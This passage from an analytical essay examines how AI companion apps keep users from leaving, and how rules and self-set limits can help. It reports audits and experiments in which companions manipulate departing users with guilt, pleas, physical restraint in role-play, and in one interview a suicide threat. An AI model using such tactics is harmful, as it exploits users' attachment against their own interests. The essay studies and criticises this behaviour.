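A person who cannot find the right setting, or does not trust it, can still close the app. Leaving is the simplest override because it stops the whole influence loop and needs no menu. When someone closes a social media feed, the software can do nothing about it until the next notification. Leaving a companion app is more of a social act. The user has been talking to something that writes like a friend, and leaving a friend mid-conversation feels rude, so many people type a goodbye first.

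A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave while he is still there to read a reply. Suppose the late-night companion's user writes at half past midnight that he needs to sleep. He will probably wait a few seconds for the reply, so the app has one message in which to wish him good night or try to persuade him to stay. If the app earns more from longer conversations, its maker has a reason to prefer that it try to persuade him.

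Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often users say goodbye before leaving. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". People said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The share passed 50% among some of the longest conversations. They conclude that more involved users are especially likely to signal that they are leaving. That may be right, but longer conversations also contain more messages in which one of the 60 expressions could appear.

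### How six apps answered 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye, using the same companions the public uses. The language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team did this 200 times on each app, for a total of 1,200 goodbyes, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

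Five of the apps gave manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes (37.4%). The first version of the paper reported 43%. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
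| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: staying will bring a reward | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint: the user may not go | Grabs the user by the arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Asks what the user had for dinner | 3% |

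The last example is invented. The others are messages from the audit that the researchers used in their later experiments. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies contained two tactics.

This is a broad definition of manipulation. A human friend might say "You're leaving already?", and few people would object. Replies that claim emotional harm or refuse to let the user go are harder to excuse. These made up at most 129 of the 1,000 replies. That is still about 13%, after conversations of only four exchanges.

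The sixth app, Flourish, served as a contrast. It focuses on mental health and operates as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. The researchers expected it to let users leave. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so a companion can evidently hold a friendly conversation without pressing the user to stay at the end.

Flourish differs from the other five apps in too many ways for the audit to show why. Advertising alone doesn't explain the difference well, because Chai carries adverts and had the lowest rate of those five, while Replika had none and more than twice Chai's rate. The choice of character may also matter. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written to be jealous might well grab the user's arm. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour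 comes from training, developers' instructions or an unintended side effect.

### What people did after the reply

De Freitas and colleagues next ran three experiments to test whether the tactics work. The final samples add up to 3,458 American adults, although the paper's abstract gives 3,300. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, running on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye and wait for the answer. One group received a kind farewell, and five other groups each received one of the tactics in the table, excluding the rarest. A button for ending the conversation then appeared, and people could press it at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

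| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit, 0–100 (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

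Every tactic kept people longer than the kind farewell did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, raising the average number of messages from 0.23 after a kind farewell to 3.60. That is an increase of more than 14 times, but it is so large partly because people wrote almost nothing after a kind farewell. The same message kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

The researchers also asked people how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the promise of "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a sharp retort and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. De Freitas and colleagues take this to mean that the tactics keep people talking without giving them anything they like. The experiment assigned the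 replies at random but not the feelings, so the evidence that the tactics work is stronger than the evidence for why they work.

The researchers then read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and 42.8% of people answered politely. One person offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST" just after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm. Another, told that Jessie existed solely for them, replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

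Much of what the researchers counted as engagement was therefore people trying to leave. Some of it may also have occurred because the other replies, unlike the kind farewell, invited an answer. Even a harmless question, such as "Shall I remember that recipe for next time?", might have kept people typing. Adding a group that received such a question would show how much of the increase came from emotional pressure.

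Jessie's users had an override that worked and was easy to find, yet many wrote to Jessie again before using it, even though they had little relationship to protect. In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. De Freitas and colleagues did not test companions that people had known for months, and they suggest that guilt might matter more with those companions.

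### What the tactics cost the company

The third experiment measured the risk to the company. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with a companion from a fictional firm and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, intention to quit was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 70 after it claimed to need the user. These two replies also made people more willing to warn others about the app and to hold the company legally liable.

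The promise of "one more thing" had none of these effects, although people did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The experiment therefore detected no harm to the company from the tactic that held people longest. If companies respond only to customers' anger, they may give up the crude pleas and keep the subtle ones. But these participants judged a made-up company on one message, and those who said they would quit might not actually do so. A real user who reads the same hook every night may also get tired of it.

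### Relationships that resist ending

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults whose relationships with AI companions had lasted from about a month to two years. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again several years later for the study, her companion told her it had missed her. A man who wanted to leave another app, Kindroid, went back because his companions moved and waved so realistically. A third participant wanted to break up with a possessive companion on Character.ai. She recalled that it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The relationship ended, but she is now scared to try another.

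Some companions put pressure on their users long before any goodbye. One asked its user over and over whether she really loved it. Another sent "Hey, where are you?" while its user was in her boyfriend's city. A third blocked its user whenever they quarrelled. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define these as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests and against their own. The category includes older tricks such as "confirmshaming", in which a website words the button for refusing an offer to make people feel bad about pressing it. A companion can go further because it can reply to the refusal. The user can plainly see the plea, but what it implies is deceptive, for example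 that the companion will be lonely, or will die, once the user has gone.

To apply this definition, we need to know whose interests a message serves. The quarrels that led to a payment fit it easily. The suicide threat fits less well, because a company gains little from frightening a customer away for good. Another user had based that companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role. Klenk's idea of manipulation as carelessness suits this case better, since the company apparently let a character make such threats without checking how it would treat someone who wanted to leave.

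One such conversation is enough to show that a companion can threaten suicide and that its maker has a problem to fix. But even in a random sample of 16, one case would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 30%. The interviews are more useful for deciding what to test next. Guilt explained nothing after 15 minutes with Jessie, but several of the 16 described feeling responsible for a companion's happiness, so a longer experiment might find that guilt keeps people from leaving.

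Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. They also advise against ending every message with a question, because people in healthy relationships leave each other some space.

### When people value the attachment

Defenders of companion apps can reply that adults are free to choose an attachment and that many are glad of it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives this reply some support from the same 16 people. Participants said the relationships had improved their well-being, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. Some felt more confident about waiting for a human partner who would treat them well. But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit and said it had left them less interested in romance with people.

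Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether these people would have felt better anyway. Still, they gave understandable reasons for valuing their companions, and an outsider who treats every late conversation as a failed attempt to leave ignores those reasons.

The reply is a much stronger argument for having a companion than for having it plead with users at the end of a conversation. A user who wants to stay can do so just as easily after a plain "Good night", so the plea mainly affects users who have already decided to leave.

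The best argument for letting a companion ask the user to stay is that some people want a companion who misses them, and would find one that didn't mind their leaving rather cold. An app could let these people turn the pleas on and still provide an exit button that ends the session without a further reply from the character. Leaving the pleas off by default would be safer, because Jessie's users also had an exit button, and many replied to her before using it.

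### What China's rules require

China now directly regulates what happens when a user leaves an AI companion. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that do not involve such interaction.

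Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit. When a user asks to leave by using a window control, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must promptly stop the service and must not obstruct the exit, for example by continuing the interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that an earlier draft applied this duty to "emotional companionship services" without defining the term. The final version applies it to every service the rules cover.

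On a strict reading, Article 19 bans all six tactics from the audit, because each prolongs a conversation that the user has asked to end. But the article does not specify which words count as asking. If "I'm off to bed" counts, a companion may not reply with "before you go", but if only a command such as "exit" counts, an ordinary goodbye gives the user no more protection than before. Companies could detect goodbyes as De Freitas and colleagues did, with a list of 60 expressions. An app that shut down at every match would sometimes cut off a user who was describing a goodbye to someone else. It could avoid this by leaving the window open and replying with a short farewell that contains no question or request.

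Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so much that users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 forbids making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Under Article 18, a provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must prominently remind the user that the content comes from an AI. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The reminder about AI will probably have as little effect as the plain AI labels that researchers have tested.

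Article 19 would stop the companion from begging its user to stay at half past midnight, but it does not mention the message the companion sends at 23.40 the next night. The maker could argue that Article 10 does not apply because its goal is conversation time and dependence is only a by-product. Article 8 looks more promising, but a regulator might have to prove both that the app pandered to the user and that his relationships suffered.

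Where no other law sets a penalty, fines reach 100,000 yuan for serious breaches or refusal to correct them, and 200,000 yuan for harm to someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford either fine, but regulators can also order it to stop the service, which is a much stronger threat.

### Companions that companies took away

The Chinese rules ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, but several of the country's largest technology companies withdrew their companion features altogether. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Tencent removed them from its Yuanbao app in June and that Alibaba planned to start removing them from Qwen on 10 July. ByteDance set 15 July for Doubao, which had more than 300 million monthly users. Maynard's *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*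 interprets the removals as an effort to clear out a newly regulated category before the rules applied. For a company whose main product is a general assistant, closing the feature may have seemed cheaper than checking ages and watching for dependence.

*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes the effect on Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She never got to say goodbye and cried for days. She compared the loss to parents forcing a couple apart. Other users spoke of an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

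A company can cause similar grief without shutting down its app. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users reported reactions like grief. Their companions no longer behaved as expected, and users could not undo the update themselves.

This grief does not show whether the companies or the regulators were wrong. A regulator worried about dependence could point to Li as an example, since people who lose something addictive also miss it badly. But a sudden ending is hardest on the most attached users, whom rules against dependence are supposed to protect.

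Some of this harm is avoidable even when a closure is justified. Article 20 of the Chinese rules requires providers to tell users before ending a service or, if they can't, to announce the ending promptly. The earliest removals came before this duty took effect. Article 16 lets users copy their chat records, so someone in Li's position could keep two years of messages and perhaps ask another model to imitate her companion, though she might not accept the imitation as him. A provider could also let users choose when to have a last conversation. Neither a notice nor a chat record will support the people who turn to AI for comfort, and Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should explore how to support them.

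Users cannot have a veto over every change, however. The maker of the companion that threatened suicide ought to stop such threats without waiting for everyone's consent, even if some users enjoy the drama. Many other changes can wait, so a company that wants to retire an old model or give its characters a new tone could announce the change weeks ahead and let existing users keep the old version for a while.

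## Limits people set in advance on their own use

The user of the late-night companion may not want to stop talking at half past midnight, however easy it is to leave. That afternoon he wanted to be asleep by eleven, and the next morning he will wish he had been. With a control offered during the conversation, such as a button marked "End chat?", he has to decide at the hour when he is most likely to choose to keep talking.

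Precommitment is when a person limits in advance what they can do later, so that they act on the wish they had when calmer. The classic example is in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his sailors' ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster based an account of self-control on the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. A fully rational man would not need the ropes, but Ulysses is not simply irrational either, because he knows his weakness and plans around it. According to Elster, people bind themselves when they make one decision so that they are more likely to carry out another one later. The earlier decision must start some process in the outside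 world, and it must be easier to make than the later one would have been without it. A user meets both conditions if he blocks an app's messages after 23.00 on an afternoon when he feels no pull towards them. A private resolution to stop at 23.00 does not count, because it changes nothing outside his head.

### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this conflict mathematically. They begin with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, although the guest may hope someone will take it away. Platforms make the same mistake when they treat time spent as a measure of what people want.

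The user in the model looks at posts or videos one at a time. An impulsive part of the user reacts first. If the current item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. The reflective part can end the session only when the impulsive part has lost interest. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes into account what the impulsive part will do. The model has four main quantities:

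- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective part while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise have done in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item makes the impulsive part want another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

At first the user gains *v* − *W* from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the reflective part has had enough, but the user carries on until the impulse lapses. That takes a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. The expected totals for one visit are therefore

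Items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away altogether.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform makes its videos increasingly moreish without improving them.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
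| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, since a visit would be worth −4 | 0 |

The user now watches ten videos instead of five, but the value they get falls from 5 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly the content makes people want more) changes, the level that maximises use always leaves the user with zero net value. A company that measured only the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit.

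Longer visits can also be a good sign. If *p* is 0 and the company raises *q* to 0.875 by offering videos that hold the user's interest for longer, he again watches eight per visit, but they are worth 8 to him instead of 2. The company cannot tell the two cases apart by counting videos, so it can misjudge whether longer visits are good for its users even if it wants them to be happy. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, more tempting items are also more valuable, and use and value rise together up to a point.

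In the same example, the user who watches eight videos on average gets a net value of 2. The best fixed cap for him is seven videos per visit. It reduces his average to about 5.4 videos but raises the value only to about 2.5, because it sometimes stops him while he is still enjoying himself and often comes after he has had enough. A short pause before each video could work better. If the pause let enough impulses fade to lower *p* from 0.75 to 0.5, the value would rise to 4, minus any value he lost by waiting.

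The model assumes that the content does not adapt during a visit and that past use does not change what the user wants later, so it leaves out some of what makes the late-night companion hard to stop using. It also assumes that the reflective part's preferences are the user's real ones, and that assumption needs defending.

### What happened when people set their own limits

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports the best evidence on self-set limits, from an experiment with 1,933 American adults. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements in 2020 and asked them to install Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% did not want to change it.

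A randomly chosen group could use Phone Dashboard to set a daily time limit for each app. New limits applied from the following day, so nobody could loosen one mid-session by changing the setting. According to the online appendix by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, the phone warned people five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit. It closed the app when they reached it.

Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group given the feature set one. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media than people without the feature, a reduction of about 16%. The effect did not fade, so it is unlikely that people used the feature only because it was new. They were also willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep it for three more weeks, which suggests that they expected to have trouble limiting their use without it.

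In a separate part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three paid weeks, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group. This suggests that heavy use is partly a habit, so using less under a limit makes it somewhat easier to use less in the following weeks.

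Allcott and colleagues fed these results into an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, a reduction of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes, a little under half of that estimate, as measured directly by comparing randomly assigned groups. One likely reason they did not reduce use further is that participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, and so may have seen less need for strict limits. Many could also extend a limit once they had reached it.

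Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a single limit for everybody would annoy many people who do not need one. Social media may also still do people more good than harm despite overuse. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, but estimates of the value that a single platform gives its users start at $50 billion.

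Limits probably worked better in this experiment than they would in ordinary use. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched how much they thought they should use each app, and Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had less effect. Most phones and large platforms already have such tools, but few people use them, partly because companies put them deep in settings menus. The participants were also volunteers, and the experiment took place before short videos had spread to most platforms.

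People with the limit feature reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones, but their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance. Complete abstinence may not do much more. Allcott and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks, and their well-being improved by about 0.05 standard deviations. They also cite forthcoming work by Joshi, Kaur and Song, in which college students reported fewer addictive behaviours after a course on healthy phone use. But students who have just learned that checking a phone in bed is a bad sign may be less willing to admit to it.

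### How hard a limit should be to break

A limit can give way in different ways when the person reaches it. Suppose that the companion's user has chosen to stop at 23.00.

| Kind of limit | What happens at 23.00 | What he has to do to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A notice appears and the conversation carries on | Nothing |
| One-tap limit | The app closes | Tap "ignore" |
| Delayed limit | The app closes | Ask for more time and wait 20 minutes |
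| Second person's consent | The app closes | Persuade a friend to unlock it |

Reminders often fail to limit use. The psychologist Nesi, in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin. In the controlled ones, more than 3,000 adults had five or six minutes to divide between an enjoyable activity, such as browsing Pinterest, and a dull one that paid, such as copying out text. Some first chose when a reminder should appear. The reminders rarely reduced the time people spent on the enjoyable activity and often increased it, even though this meant less pay. In one experiment, 51% believed the limit was making them spend less time on the enjoyable activity, and only 8% realised they were spending more because of it.

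Silverman and colleagues explain this as budgeting. Someone who sets aside an hour for TikTok feels free to use the whole hour, just as someone with a monthly coffee budget may spend it all. Very low limits were the exception. People randomly assigned to choose a reminder after only 10 to 40 seconds spent less time browsing than people with no limit.

In another of the experiments, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, set a daily limit with the app's own tool, and then used TikTok for two more days. The most popular limit was 60 minutes, although most people who chose it had already been using TikTok for much less than that. Only the 29% who picked the lowest option, 40 minutes, cut their use. They chose that option themselves, so they may also have been the most determined to cut down.

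These results seem to contradict the phone experiment, where limits worked well. One explanation is that Phone Dashboard closed the app, while the reminders only informed people. Another is that Phone Dashboard's guided survey led people to aim below their current use, while most TikTok users set a limit they would never have reached. Both differences probably mattered. Researchers could measure the effect of each by randomly assigning people a reminder or a block, set either just above or well below their usual time.

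Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing mostly set limits that users can dismiss with one tap. These limits interrupt the session, but users decide whether to continue only a second after they were enjoying it. If extra time starts only after a delay of, say, 20 minutes, users who request it are choosing what to do later, and they can decide more calmly if the temptation is mainly for the very next video or reply. Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen use the same idea by adding a short pause before another app opens.

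The right length for a delay depends on how long the temptation lasts. *Just One More Clip*, an economic study of short videos, argues that they make self-control harder because each clip ends before the temptation has faded, so viewers are still tempted each time they decide whether to continue. By this reasoning, a two-minute delay could help against a craving that passes in one minute but not against an attachment that has built up over three months.

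Allcott and colleagues point out that a limit nobody can relax may trap people in a choice they regret and lead them to delete the tool. To measure the trade-off between strict and flexible limits, they randomly gave people in the limit group different versions of Phone Dashboard. Some could extend a limit at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. They are comparing these versions in continuing work with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, and they regard the right amount of friction as an open question. The 16% reduction is an average over all the versions, so it does not show that a delay reduces use more than a limit people can extend with a single tap.

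Ulysses relied on his sailors to keep him tied to the mast, and he had to plug their ears with wax so that the song wouldn't sway them too. A user can similarly rely on a friend to hold the passcode to a usage limit. The friend can tell a real emergency from a craving, which software does badly, and some users would be too embarrassed to ask for the passcode. The companion itself would make a bad guard because its maker profits when the user stays.

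Groups can also bind themselves. Wait Until 8th is an American pledge by parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when most pupils are about 14. It takes effect only once ten families from the same school year have signed. A parent who holds out alone may leave a child cut off from friends who all have phones, and a shared pledge solves this problem where a private limit cannot.

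### What the European Commission found about existing tools

The European Commission has criticised the time-management tools of two large companies, first TikTok, for being too easy to ignore. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, published on 6 February 2026, describes the app's screen-time tools as "easy to dismiss" and says they introduce only "limited friction". It also says that parental controls may not be effective because parents need extra time and skill to set them up.

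The Commission reached much the same view of Meta on 10 July. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), people can easily dismiss the time-management tools on both platforms, including those Meta turns on by default for teenagers, and the tools do not meaningfully reduce use. The Commission wants both companies to introduce effective screen-time breaks, which in TikTok's case should also apply at night. It also wants design changes, such as switching off autoplay by default on Instagram and Facebook. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, autoplay makes it easier for people to continue on impulse before they can reflect on whether to stop.

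The criticism fits the experiments on reminders, but the Meta announcement gives no figures for how often people dismiss the tools or how much time they save, so outsiders cannot yet judge how strong the evidence is. Meta and TikTok could also argue that adults who change their minds should be able to carry on. That argument supports letting people choose how strict a limit will be when they set it, but it does not justify offering only limits that they can dismiss with a tap.

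These findings are preliminary. The Commission has set out its case but has not ruled that either company broke the Digital Services Act. Meta may now inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine only after these steps.

TikTok and Meta both reject the European Commission's findings. A TikTok spokesperson called them "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Meta says the Commission did not properly take into account the company's steps to protect teenagers (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *European Commission issues preliminary finding*, 2026). Outside the companies, Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta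 findings "contestable".

In November, the Commission published further preliminary findings in the TikTok case, on how the app's feed can show someone one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A time limit would shorten such a sequence but not change its content.

### Break reminders for chatbot users

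The California Legislature's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), uses reminders. An operator must clearly tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

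An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more, according to an analysis by California's Senate Judiciary Committee. Those duties would have affected how a companion chooses its messages. The reminder that survived does not change the companion's behaviour, so it is left to the child to resist it.

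There is little evidence that such a reminder will help. The plain AI label that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made no measurable difference, and the experiments with Pinterest and TikTok suggest that a reminder to stop works only when it comes well before people would normally stop. Three hours is far too late for most conversations. The late-night companion's user talks from 23.40 until one in the morning, so he would never see the notice, even if he were 15 and the company knew it. A child who saw it regularly might come to think three hours is normal. But the experiments on time limits involved adults and mostly lasted a few minutes, so they are only indirect evidence about teenagers and chatbots.

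In January 2026, industry groups complained that California was amending the law before anyone had seen how it worked (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 300 (Padilla)*, 2026). On 10 September, the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which imposes time limits on minors' use of chatbots (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Operators must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

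A time limit set by law is not precommitment, because the child does not choose it. But there is some reason not to rely on children to set their own limits. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them, and so may have little wish to restrict their use in advance.

### Why the earlier wish should win

The strictest limits raise a philosophical problem. At half past midnight, the companion's user knows things he did not know when he set the limit that afternoon. He may, for example, have just begun to talk about his father's death for the first time. If people learn as they go along, it seems odd to let their earlier, less informed selves decide. Homer's Sirens likewise promise that whoever listens will sail on knowing more.

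A limit that a person sets in advance should hold when they change their mind in the way they predicted, and give way when something happens that they did not foresee. When Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast, he told them he expected to beg for release, so they learned nothing new when he begged. But if the mast had caught fire, which he had not considered when he gave the order, the sailors would have been foolish to leave him tied up.

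Suppose a user sets a limit in the afternoon to keep himself from talking to an AI system late at night. He already expects to feel like talking at midnight, so that feeling is no reason to lift the limit. If he starts to talk about his father, that may be a reason, because he did not foresee it when he set the limit. Software cannot reliably tell these cases apart, but a delay helps separate them, since a good reason will usually still be there after 20 minutes and a passing urge may not. For emergencies, the limit needs an exception, such as a phone number or helpline that always works.

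An earlier wish also gains authority if the person keeps renewing it. If someone made a resolution in January and has resented it ever since, there is only a weak case for holding him to it in June. By contrast, many participants in the phone experiment lived with their limits for weeks, knew what they had missed, and could have loosened the limits with a day's notice, yet the limits kept reducing their use. A person who has lived both with and without a limit and keeps choosing it has already taken into account what he learned from staying up late.

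The small gain in well-being gives the objection some support. If people judged their own good much better in advance, those with limits might have become noticeably happier. But even giving up a platform completely raises well-being only slightly, so a gain from cutting use by just 22 minutes a day would be hard to detect. The result is compatible with people having been right about lost sleep and wrong about happiness when they set their limits.

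All of this applies only to people who bind themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster warned that constitutions, often described as a society binding itself, may be some people binding others. A company that sets a bedtime for adult users, or a state that sets one for teenagers, may have good reasons, but it cannot claim to be enforcing the users' own decision.

Precommitment also requires a calm moment when the person wants something different from what they want while using the system. In the first week, the companion's user had such a moment every afternoon. After three months of growing attachment, he may see no reason, even in the afternoon, to accept an offer to block messages after eleven.

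## Whether the wish to override, or not to, is the person's own

By the third month, the companion app's user may have every control he could need, including a visible switch, settings that stay as he left them, an easy exit and a limit he can set in the afternoon. He uses none of them because he likes the messages. Leaving the controls alone is his own decision if the wish to keep the messages is his own, but if the app produced that wish, the controls may not protect him even when they work perfectly.

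A person can also become so absorbed in using a control that she neglects the rest of her life. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells a case from 1986 about a middle-aged American woman with severe chronic pain. Her doctors placed an electrode in her thalamus, a region deep in the brain, and gave her a device to switch on and adjust the current. She found the stimulation erotic and turned it up almost to full power. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and spent whole days stimulating herself, even though it disturbed her heart rhythm several times. She developed an open sore on her finger from adjusting the current. She finally sought help under pressure from her family.

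Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a desire is a person's own. Some concern what the person thinks of the desire now, and others concern how it arose or what the person's relationships and circumstances are like.

### Wanting to have a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt based his test of whether a desire is a person's own on second-order volitions. A person has a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire to be the one that leads him to act. Frankfurt imagined two addicts who crave the same drug and cannot stop taking it. One hates his craving and wants not to act on it. The other is glad of it and would try to revive it if it faded. On Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict gives in to a force that is not his own, whereas the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own, even though he could not have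 done otherwise.

By this test, the user's wish to talk to the companion is his own if he is glad that he looks forward to 23.40, but not if he lies awake afterwards wanting to be rid of the wish.

The theory also explains how a device that acts on the brain could increase autonomy. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (2017) applies it to severe depression. A patient may still want to be moved by the desire to see friends, but that wish no longer leads her to act. If electrical stimulation restores the link, she can again act on desires she endorsed all along.

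The oldest objection is a regress. If a desire becomes mine because I have a second-order desire in its favour, then something must make the second-order desire mine too, and a third-order desire only raises the same question again. Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that higher-order desires are just more desires, and that being higher-order gives them no special authority over the rest.

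Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing to a desire wholeheartedly. Someone who has checked a sum and no longer doubts the answer can reasonably stop checking. This fairly describes how people settle ordinary conflicts, but a skilled enough manipulator will also leave the victim with no doubts.

Alfred Mele illustrated this problem in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values her work above almost everything. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but more easy-going. The dean wants more output, so he has brainwashers give Beth values like Ann's without her knowledge. Beth now endorses her new zeal as wholeheartedly as Ann does, so Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both. Frankfurt accepted this, because he thought that a person to whom a manipulator had given a whole new character would still be responsible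 for acting on it.

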